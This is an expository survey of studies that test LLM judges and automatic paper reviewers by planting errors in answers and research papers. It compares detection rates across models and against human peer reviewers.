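Asking the same judge to compare the two texts directly can show whether its scores lost detail. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as inconsistent if it gives two answers equal scores but prefers one of them in a pairwise choice. This is a rather strict test of the judge, since anyone who has to round will sometimes do it. It is more useful as a measure of how much the scores leave out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used a finer measure, the average of two scores for each answer, and still found widespread disagreement with the judge's pairwise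 choices. GPT-5-Chat was among the more consistent judges, but it also did poorly on the harder set of questions.

Whether an unchanged score is a failure depends partly on what the score is for. Full marks for an essay with one misspelled word do the student no harm, but a developer who trains a model on such scores has a problem, even if it was reasonable to round away the error. A serious error, such as the loss of a fact the answer depends on, should usually lower the score even on a three-point scale.

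### What a reference answer adds

FBI's most encouraging result is the fall in long-form misses from 57% to 26% when GPT-4-Turbo had a reference answer. Part of the fall comes from a change in what counts as a miss. With the reference answer, a score of 9 counted as catching the error, so a judge that gave every text a 9 would be credited with catching them all. GPT-4-Turbo caught 392 of the 528 long-form errors by this measure, but 215 of those catches were scores of 9.

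The reference was also unrealistically good because it was the original answer, so the mutant often matched it word for word except where the error was. A real reference answer would differ from a student's or a model's answer in almost every sentence. Seeing the two texts together can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pairwise choice allowed that too and GPT-4-Turbo still missed most of the long-form errors. The reference set-up also identified the correct text. Even then, the judge gave a perfect 10 to 36 of the 69 answers that had lost a necessary fact.

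The reference still helps a good deal with long-form writing and factual errors when reactions to neutral edits are subtracted. It raises the remaining difference from 14 to 37 points for long-form writing and from 17 to 52 for factual errors. For instruction-following, the difference is 14 points with or without the reference. This makes sense, because a request for a four-line poem containing certain words has many good answers, and seeing one reveals little about whether another is good.

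Later studies found the same divide. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs of answers and measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect answers. The judge scored 0.645 without help and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the gain was mechanical, since a correct answer repeated the reference. When the task was to find errors in summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference tended to make the judge flag correct sentences as errors, although that effect was statistically fragile. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small judge model Kev-4B reached 88% accuracy with a reference on questions that mostly had one right answer. On precise instruction-following, its accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

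Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages on questions that have right answers. Judges that weren't given a reference answer tended to give too much credit to incorrect answers. In the most extreme case, adding a reference reversed 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts. The changes generally agreed with human annotations on a subset of the answers.

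A likely reason is that the judge often doesn't know the answer either. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges agreed less with human annotators on questions the judges could not answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two small open models without the answer key could not tell right answers about solar-cell materials from wrong ones. With the key, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judged 85% of the answers correctly but still accepted 17% of the wrong ones.

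An incomplete or wrong reference answer can introduce grading errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that reference-based judging of 624 answers was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately incorrect solution to grade students' physics work against sometimes gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it did not match that solution.

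That result suggests judges defer too much to the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a different problem when it replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. The judges were supposed to follow the reference, but their scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. So a judge may follow a reference it should doubt or ignore one it should follow, perhaps depending on how confident it is about the subject.

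References are therefore of limited use for judging open-ended arguments. An essay on whether a promise to a dying friend is binding could be sound in many ways and could reach either conclusion. A judge given a single model essay as the reference might penalize disagreement with that essay instead of bad reasoning.

### Newer judges and new planted errors

Several teams have adapted the FBI design. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses more than 4,000 altered outputs to test judges that handle images as well as text. *MAWILE* (2026) is a testing tool that specifies in advance how each operator should change the verdict. Two other projects give a better idea of how newer judges handle planted errors in text, and their results seem at first to conflict.

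In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o expand correct exam answers into explanations of three to five sentences. GPT-4o then wrote a flawed version of each explanation, with a made-up fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between the two versions. Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of error.

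That is far better than GPT-4-Turbo managed on FBI, but the task was easier because the texts were short and the judges only had to choose between two of them, so guessing would be right half the time. On 139 harder pairs, the best judge overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 76% of the time. It was right on 81% of the pairs with made-up facts but only 37% of those with missing qualifications, which is worse than guessing. With only 30 pairs of that kind, the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 52%. Still, missing material was also among the hardest errors to catch in FBI. This may be because a false statement gives the judge something to check, while a text with a missing qualification may look cleaner.

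Judges' accuracy also depends on which model plants the errors. When Li and colleagues had a Claude model write the flawed answers, accuracy was up to 40 points lower, even though the errors were rated equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed much the same on most measures. A detection rate for one set of flawed answers is therefore better evidence of which judge is stronger than of how many errors a judge will catch elsewhere.

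Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, got much worse results with longer medical answers. They planted a single error in each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missing drug warning, then scored the original and the altered answer separately with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. Clinicians checked a sample, and 80% of their reviews said the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Yet on all three benchmarks, the two versions most often got the same score.

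Farrow and colleagues gave a judge one point for each pair in which it scored the original higher and half a point for each tie. A judge that detected no errors would average 0.5, and a perfect judge would average 1. The best result was 0.599, on a benchmark called HealthBench, which means the original won about 20 percentage points more often than the mutant did. Because a mutant should never win, the pairs it wins give an estimate of the noise, much as neutral edits do.

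A stronger judge would not necessarily help. Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 did the grading. The main problem was that the rubrics often had no criterion covering the altered fact. If a rubric has a criterion for recommending the right drug but none for the dose, a judge that ignores a hundredfold overdose has applied it correctly. Criteria that name likely errors catch more of them, but they also led the grader to reject genuine evidence as fabricated.

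Another approach is to check every claim against outside sources. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, and their checker flagged the planted error in about 78% of them. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the originals, though nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 78% counts only flags on the planted error, while the 55% counts a flag anywhere in the answer. A fair control would measure how often the checker flags the same sentence in its original form.

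## Broken reasoning in research papers and automatic reviews

Checking whether a paper's conclusion follows from its own results is harder than looking up a fact such as a drug dose, because it depends on how the parts of the paper fit together. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers notice when those parts no longer fit. These systems, usually built around an LLM, act as both critic and judge. They read a research paper and write the kind of report a conference would get from a human expert, often with a score.

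Some earlier studies found automatic reviewers to be on par with human ones, while others found that they missed obvious errors. Dycke and Gurevych attribute this conflict partly to the mixture of skills that reviewing requires. Deciding whether a paper beats the best existing methods, for example, takes knowledge of the field at the time. They therefore built a test of a single skill, checking whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results, which mostly takes careful reading.

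### The logic of a sound paper

They divide a paper into four levels. The *method* is how the researchers set up the experiment, and the *results* are the measurements it produced. The *conclusions* interpret the results, and the *findings* sum up the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. In an invented example, the method is to train a model in a new way and test it on 1,000 mathematics problems. The result is that it answers 65% correctly, compared with 60% after the usual training. The conclusion is that the new training raises accuracy on this test by five percentage points, and the finding is that it helps models with problems of this kind.

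Each level has to support the next. If $C(f)$ is the set of conclusions behind a finding $f$, and $R(c)$ the set of results behind a conclusion $c$, then:

- $f$ is sound if every conclusion in $C(f)$ is sound and together they support $f$;
- $c$ is sound if every result in $R(c)$ is sound and together they support $c$;
- a result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

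A paper is sound only if all of its findings are. The model also assumes that $C(f)$ and $R(c)$ contain nothing superfluous, so losing any one item leaves the level above without enough support. A single edit can therefore make a whole paper unsound. This standard is strict, because real papers often support one claim with several experiments, and the claim may still have enough support after one of them is weakened.

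Dycke and Gurevych left the method alone, since judging it requires background knowledge. They broke only the links between results, conclusions and findings.

### Breaking one link

The pipeline starts by extracting this structure from the paper. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists the paper's claimed contributions, keeps the ones that rest on experiments and ranks them by their importance to the paper's goal. It then lists the conclusions and links them to the findings, and lists the results and links them to the conclusions. For each item, it writes a summary and cites the source passage. Three researchers checked 139 of the items and judged 77% of them accurate. The model had cited the wrong passage in 12% of cases, so Dycke and Gurevych changed the instructions to require exact quotations.

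Next, the model breaks one link beneath the most important finding. There are three mutation operators, each with an example from the data:

| Level edited | What the operator does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition | a speech model beats text-only baselines and earlier speech models | it beats all existing models |
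| Conclusion | adds an outcome that the experiments never produced | a method raises accuracy by 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | it raises accuracy by 5%, with an even greater gain of 7% |
| Result | weakens or negates a result but keeps the conclusion | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907 | the score is 0.807 |

The model then rewrites the passages, table entries and captions that mention the altered item, but leaves the figures as they are. Finally, an LLM judge checks that the mutant is unsound, plausible and otherwise unchanged. If the mutant fails, the pipeline tries again with the next finding on the list.

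For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made four neutral versions of each paper. One switches sentences between the active and passive voice, another switches between American and British spelling, a third adds small language mistakes, and the fourth adds white space and moves tables and captions to the end. A reviewer could reasonably object to the language mistakes, so that version is not perfectly neutral. On average, the neutral edits hardly changed most systems' reviews.

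The base texts were 133 papers that major AI conferences accepted in 2023–2025, so their original reasoning is more likely to be sound than that of student essays. The test set contained 391 mutants and 540 neutral versions of these papers. On average, the neutral versions differed from the originals by 771 characters and the mutants by 579, so a system that reacted only to the amount of changed text would react more to the neutral versions.

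### Comparing the reviews

Twelve automatic reviewers wrote a report on every original and every altered version. Nine of them used five general models prompted to write a review: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. All except GPT-4.1 were also run with the conference's reviewing guidelines added. The other three were TreeReviewer, which divides the job among several copies of a model, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which use models fine-tuned on peer reviews.

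The detection criterion was a shift in average reviews. Dycke and Gurevych did not ask whether a review named the planted flaw, because a reasonable reviewer might devote the report to a more serious problem, such as a lack of novelty. They compared each review of an altered paper with the same system's review of the original on three measures:

- **Soundness comments:** the number of comments on the paper's research logic, which should rise.
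- **Positive statements:** the share of the review's statements that are positive, which should fall.
- **Score:** the overall rating, which should also fall.

Suppose the review of the original paper contains ten statements, five of them positive. If the review of the mutant contains the same statements plus one criticism of the broken link, it has one more soundness comment, and its share of positive statements is 45% (5 of 11) instead of 50%.

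A *mixed-effects model* then tests whether mutants change the reviews more than neutral edits do. In outline, it treats the change in a measure for version $v$ of paper $p$ as

$$\Delta_{pv}=\alpha+\beta\,d_{pv}+u_p+\varepsilon_{pv}$$

where $d_{pv}$ is 1 for a mutant and 0 for a neutral version. The number of interest is $\beta$, the extra effect of damaging the logic. The term $u_p$ is needed because every version of a paper is compared with the same original review. If that review happened to be unusually harsh, all the altered versions would seem to improve on it. The last term is the remaining noise.

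To rank the systems, Dycke and Gurevych also calculated a standardized difference for each measure and averaged the three:

$$z=\frac{|\text{average change for mutants}-\text{average change for neutral versions}|}{\text{standard deviation of the changes for neutral versions}}$$

A z of 1 means that breaking the logic shifts the average review by as much as a neutral edit typically shifts a single review. The formula ignores direction, so a system that gave the mutants better reviews than the neutral versions would also get a high z.

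### The null result

None of the twelve systems reacted significantly more to broken logic than to neutral edits on any measure. The table gives the results for seven of them and for an artificial reviewer with information about every flaw. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of edit have the same effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values in the table are not corrected for running many tests.

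| Reviewer | z | p, soundness comments | p, positive statements | p, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed artificial reviewer | 1.702 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.126 | 0.641 | 0.488 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, generic prompt | 0.078 | 0.242 | 0.163 | 0.058 |
| Phi-4, generic prompt | 0.072 | 0.503 | 0.035 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-14B, generic prompt | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.011 | 0.463 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.042 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.162 |
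| TreeReviewer | 0.040 | 0.687 | 0.121 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, generic prompt | 0.018 | 0.813 | 0.936 | 0.604 |

Two of the p-values for real systems were below 0.05, but chance alone would produce about two in 36 tests (twelve systems on three measures). After the correction for multiple tests, the lowest p-value for a real system was 0.068.

The ranking probably means little. Because z cannot be negative, even a system that reacted identically to both kinds of edit would get a z of about 0.05 with samples of this size, and the twelve systems averaged 0.057. Reviewer2 ranked first, but none of its three p-values is close to significant. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that the generic prompts did better because reviewing guidelines distract a model, but the differences are too small to support that.

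### The informed artificial reviewer

A null result could also mean that the measures are too insensitive to show when a reviewer has caught a flaw. To check this, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer called the oracle. It starts with GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and paraphrases it for each altered version. For a mutant, it also adds a comment on the planted flaw and lowers the score by a random amount. Its reviews of mutants differed significantly from its reviews of neutral versions on all three measures, so the measures can change when a review reports the flaw.

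But the oracle is a much easier case than a real reviewer, because its reviews hardly vary. Dycke and Gurevych measured overlap as the fraction of all points in two reviews of the same paper that appeared in both. Between reviews of the original and a neutral version, the overlap was 0.96 for the oracle and 0.27 to 0.57 for the real systems they measured. So even the most consistent real system changed a large part of its review after an edit that should not have mattered. The output of Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer was also partly random, so their reviews would have varied somewhat without any edit.

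This variation affects z directly. If a reviewer lowers a paper's score by one point for a flaw, and neutral edits move the score with a standard deviation of half a point, the score's z is 2. If the standard deviation is two points, z is 0.5. So a real reviewer that noticed every flaw could have a z well below the oracle's 1.702.

The oracle also always adds a criticism. A real system may write about the same number of weaknesses for every paper, so a comment on the broken link would replace another. In the example of ten statements, the positive share would stay at 50%, and the count of soundness comments would not change if the replaced comment was also about soundness. Only the score could then reflect that the review had named the flaw. A better check would insert the comment into new reviews by the real systems, sometimes adding it and sometimes replacing another comment with it.

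### What the null result rules out

Dycke and Gurevych conclude that automatic reviewers "clearly lack this skill". Their statistics support a narrower claim, because a non-significant difference does not prove that there is no effect. A simple formula shows how large an effect could have escaped the test:

$$\text{shift in standard deviations}=\frac{\text{detection rate}\times\text{penalty for a caught flaw}}{\text{standard deviation after neutral edits}}$$

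If the penalty for a caught flaw is one standard deviation, a system that catches 70% of the flaws shifts its average score by 0.7 standard deviations, which this test would almost certainly detect. A system that catches 12% shifts it by 0.12. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.06 for most of the twelve systems, so the test would miss the smaller shift about half the time, and more often after the correction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that none of these systems regularly caught and penalized broken logic, but it can't rule out that they occasionally did.

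The p-values are weak evidence of such catches. For the share of positive statements, six of the twelve are below 0.17, and chance alone would put about two there. But all the systems reviewed the same papers, and a p-value does not show whether the mutants fared worse or better. Dycke and Gurevych tested each system separately, and a single test that pooled all twelve might find a small effect. They released the systems' outputs, so other researchers could run this test.

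Averages can also hide score changes that cancel out. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that rewording abstracts barely changed some reviewers' average scores, even though papers that originally scored low tended to gain points and those that scored high tended to lose them.

### Whether the mutants were really worse

The null result also depends on the quality of the mutants. Three language-processing researchers examined 92 cases from ten papers, with the edits highlighted, and judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper less sound. Their agreement was weak, with an S of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random answers. If all three answered yes or no on each of the 25 shared cases, they must have split two to one on about 15 of them, which the majority vote doesn't show. Some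 disagreements were over edits as small as inserting the word "significant".

But harmless mutants alone are unlikely to explain the result. Even if only 60% of the mutants were worse than the originals, a reviewer that caught every real flaw would show 60% of the full effect, far more than any system showed.

A more serious question is how easily a reader could notice the flaws. The annotators saw each edit highlighted next to an outline of the logic it was meant to break, while a reviewer sees only the edited paper and has to find the mismatch. To catch the unsupported 7% gain, a reviewer has to search the results and notice that the figure isn't there. Human reviewers might let the claim to beat all existing models pass as exaggeration, or mention it briefly without changing their score.

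The altered consistency score may be even harder to detect, because 0.807 is not wrong in itself and the reader does not know that it was originally 0.907. The change creates a flaw only if some conclusion depends on the higher number. A claim that ChatGPT is more consistent than a model with a score of 0.85 would plainly contradict the new score. But 0.807 may support a claim that ChatGPT is fairly consistent almost as well as 0.907 did, which would make the mutant close to equivalent. Dycke and Gurevych's operator can also shrink a large improvement to a marginal one, which still supports the conclusion that the new method is better.

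Some systems may never have received the relevant passage, because Dycke and Gurevych removed all appendices and cut off the ends of papers that were too long for a model to handle well. They suspect the cuts hurt Phi-4 when the conference guidelines took up some of its limited space. They also didn't ask human reviewers to assess the mutants without highlighting, so there is no human detection rate for comparison.

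### The authors' replies

Dycke and Gurevych anticipate several of these objections. They attribute the annotators' disagreement to the subjectivity of peer review and rely on the neutral versions and the large sample to deal with the remaining noise. This works for random noise, but a flaw that no reader could notice weakens the measured effect regardless of sample size.

Dycke and Gurevych accept that the planted flaws probably differ from the mistakes researchers really make. They argue that the test is still informative because a system that fails under these controlled conditions will also fail on real papers, although one that passes might fail on them too. This argument holds if the planted flaws are at least as easy to notice as natural ones, which they sometimes are. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, found that newer models detected severe flaws planted in research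 proposals but often missed subtler natural ones. However, Dycke and Gurevych designed their edits to be small and plausible, so some may be harder to spot than a real paper's worst mistake.

They also address an earlier study by Zhang and Abernethy, which reported that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors in withdrawn papers. They argue that finding many of those errors takes memory more than reasoning. For example, a model can spot a mistake in a standard formula by remembering the correct version. That is plausible, but the studies also used different detection criteria. Zhang and Abernethy counted the errors that a model named, and a system could name a fair number of errors without much change in its average review.

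### A second test on the same papers

A later experiment used that stricter criterion on the same mutants. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, took 115 of the papers, each with one mutant for each of the three edits, and asked whether any weakness listed in a review identified the planted flaw. This is a partial replication, since it shares an author and the data with the original but changes both the systems and the criterion. The table gives the detection rates:

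| Reviewer | Model | Finding | Result | Conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained to review | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained to review | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained to review | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
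| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained to review | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the flaws still went unreported, which supports a weaker form of the original conclusion. But rates of 15% to 27% are well above zero, so at least some of the mutants contain flaws that a system can find by reading the paper. A test of average reviews could also easily miss the effect at roughly these rates. The comparison is indirect because even the reviewing systems used in both experiments ran on different models.

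Altered findings were the hardest flaws for most systems to catch, perhaps because an exaggerated claim reads like normal academic ambition. ProReviewer, the best system, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, which it updates when later sections support or contradict them. It caught more flaws with a small model than other systems did with a much larger one, so how a system reads may matter as much as model size. ProReviewer had logged some of the flaws it missed but left them out of the final review, much as GPT-4-Turbo sometimes described an error without changing the score.

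An LLM judge decided whether each review had named the flaw. In a check of 50 of its decisions, people agreed with 88% of the catches it reported. In some of the mistaken catches, the judge had accepted a general request, such as one to discuss how widely the results apply, as identifying an overstated finding. The catch rates also lack a control, and reviews of the undamaged papers might complain about overstated claims too.

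### Newer models

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey from September 2026, still cites the null result as evidence that automatic reviewers are insensitive to soundness. But the experiment used systems that are old by late 2026. GPT-4.1 and the version of DeepSeek-V3 it used date from spring 2025, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Reviewer2 uses Llama 2, from 2023.

The choice of model can strongly affect detection rates. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in conference papers and counted one as caught if at least one of several reviews named it. Replacing a GPT model with Claude Sonnet 4 in one existing reviewing system considerably improved its detection rate, especially for contradictions of a paper's main claims. These edits were often blunter than Dycke and Gurevych's. For example, one changed the claim that an image model can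 defend itself against attacks to say that it cannot. Detection rates were also much higher in other tests on whole papers, including *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), where GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 planted errors.

More capable models can still be poor judges of soundness. Ho and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, research proposals taken from real conference submissions, with the results removed. Under a standard prompt, the models on average approved 74% of the proposals whose full papers human reviewers had rated low on soundness. GPT-5.4 rejected the most of these, 65%, while approving 75% of the sound ones. When instructed to reject anything not clearly strong, it rejected essentially every proposal, sound or not. Such indiscriminate rejection would correctly earn no credit under Dycke and Gurevych's comparison with neutral versions.

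## Planted errors in whole papers, for human and AI reviewers

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test their human reviewers long before anyone tested an LLM this way. Their experiments provide an estimate, missing from Dycke and Gurevych's study, of how many planted errors expert readers find when nobody highlights them.

### Human reviewers

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a clinical trial in which propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the report and sent it to all 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 199 who returned a review with a recommendation found about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. The trial's results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice. Dycke and Gurevych later planted this same kind of flaw.

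In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn altered a real paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They introduced eight weaknesses and sent the paper to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. They wanted to see whether reviews improve when reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither change made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found.

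The *BMJ* then tested training for reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received three papers several months apart, the first before any training. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports results for all 607 reviewers. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time.

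Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group about two, but six months later the difference had disappeared. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors. In the migraine experiment they found 39% of the major ones, compared with 17% for the few who wanted to accept the paper. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers most often caught biased randomization, meaning that the patients in the two treatment groups were not comparable from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper named it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Competent reviewers would produce this pattern, since a serious error is a good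 reason to reject a paper, but so would a group in which some reviewers simply complain more. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody in these experiments reviewed a copy without the planted errors.

The averages probably understate what reviewers noticed. Two fatal errors are enough to reject a paper, so a busy reviewer who has found two has little reason to list seven more. Journals also rely on more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently had a 30% chance of catching an error, at least one would catch it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The true figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous errors.

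### Finding the passage that breaks a claim

Writing such errors by hand takes time. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used LLMs instead. They started with 623 papers from a major machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed each paper's key claims and then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The researchers told the models to create a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the text alone. The final test set has 713 altered papers, each with one error. Researchers who examined 118 of the errors judged 110 valid.

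Five models then read the damaged papers. Each listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, with the most serious first, but did not have to write a review. Xi and colleagues report *accuracy at k*, the share of papers for which at least one of the first k passages matches the planted error. A model that lists the right passage fifth succeeds at k = 6 and k = 10 but fails at k = 1 and k = 3.

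To decide whether two passages match, a program counts how many words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{number of word changes}}{\text{length of the longer passage}}$$

A passage that a model points to counts as a match if its similarity to the passage with the planted error is above 0.5, or if an LLM judge matches it to the error. Two 20-word passages that differ in six words, for example, have a similarity of 0.7. This procedure agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. It does not check the model's reasons, so a model gets credit for pointing to the right passage even if it misunderstands what is wrong there.

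| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's clear lead at k = 10 comes partly from the length of its lists. It typically named nine passages, as DeepSeek did, while Gemini typically named four and so gained nothing from the extra places. At k = 3 the models are much closer. For an editor with time to check only one passage, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were about equally useful, and each was wrong more than 90% of the time. The test included no undamaged papers, so the results do not show how many of GPT-5's other passages were false alarms and how many were mistakes already in the original papers.

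These low rates are partly due to how Xi and colleagues selected the errors. They had the model that wrote each error try to find it in the damaged paper, knowing that some claim no longer held, and discarded every error it found. Together with an earlier filter for easy errors, this removed 93% of the errors GPT-5 had written. The 39.1% is therefore GPT-5's detection rate on the hard errors that remained, not the chance that it catches a typical serious error.

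The figure includes 265 papers with errors that GPT-5 had planted and then failed to find. On its second attempt at those papers, it succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% on papers where Gemini had planted the errors. Somewhat more lenient scoring on the second attempt may explain part of the improvement. Still, a model that finds this many of the errors it missed before is not searching a paper thoroughly in a single reading.

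### Errors graded by severity

A later benchmark includes mild errors as well as serious ones, and tests each reviewer on undamaged papers too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all of them too recent to have been in the models' training data. Each paper has one clean copy and three damaged copies. A damaged copy contains one error of each of four types, and across the three copies each type appears once at each of three severities. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which leaves 357 errors in total. These examples come from the astrophysics papers:

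| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | a percentage quoted from another paper rises from 14.3 to 16.5 | an observation in another paper becomes a prediction from simulations | another paper's upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Number | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | a run time of 4 minutes becomes 6, which no longer fits the stated 200-fold speedup from 13 hours | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
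| Mathematics | a minor term changes sign | a sum becomes a product | a term with units joins an equation that has none |
| General | "effect" becomes "affect" | the text cites "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else | the abstract says that computing costs grow steeply, but the body says they grow mildly |

Twelve systems reviewed the astrophysics papers, and all but one of them also reviewed the machine-learning papers. Eight of the twelve came from running three general models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch files, with two prompts each. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Three more systems were publicly available AI reviewers. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. It combines models from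 several companies, checks equations with algebra software and numbers with code, and reads the papers that the manuscript cites.

A panel of three models from different companies read each review alongside a record of the planted errors and voted on whether the review had identified each one. The panel was unanimous in 93.5% of cases. One of the researchers checked 132 of its decisions, all on a single paper and without seeing the votes, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had counted an error as identified and the researcher disagreed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

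The table gives detection rates for astrophysics by type of error, followed by the totals for both fields.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Astrophysics total | Machine-learning total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
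| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9% | 53% | 50% | 51% | 40.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
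| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 0% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The last two rows show small open models fine-tuned for reviewing. They missed almost everything, including blatant errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. It may have learned to imitate reviews without learning to check papers, though its size and the age of its base model could also explain its poor results.

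Skepthical's lead in astrophysics comes largely from catching citation errors. These errors test recall and source-checking more than reasoning, because a reviewer can only know that another paper reported 14.3% and not 16.5% by remembering that paper or looking it up. Only Skepthical always looked up the cited papers. Claude Code could have fetched them too, but it never did in the astrophysics runs. In machine learning, several systems caught 58% to 60% of the citation errors without opening the sources, probably because the models had learned more of that literature in training.

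### Severity and difficulty

Detection mostly rises with severity. These rates are averages over all the systems except the two small fine-tuned ones:

| Type | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| | machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| | machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
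| | machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| | machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

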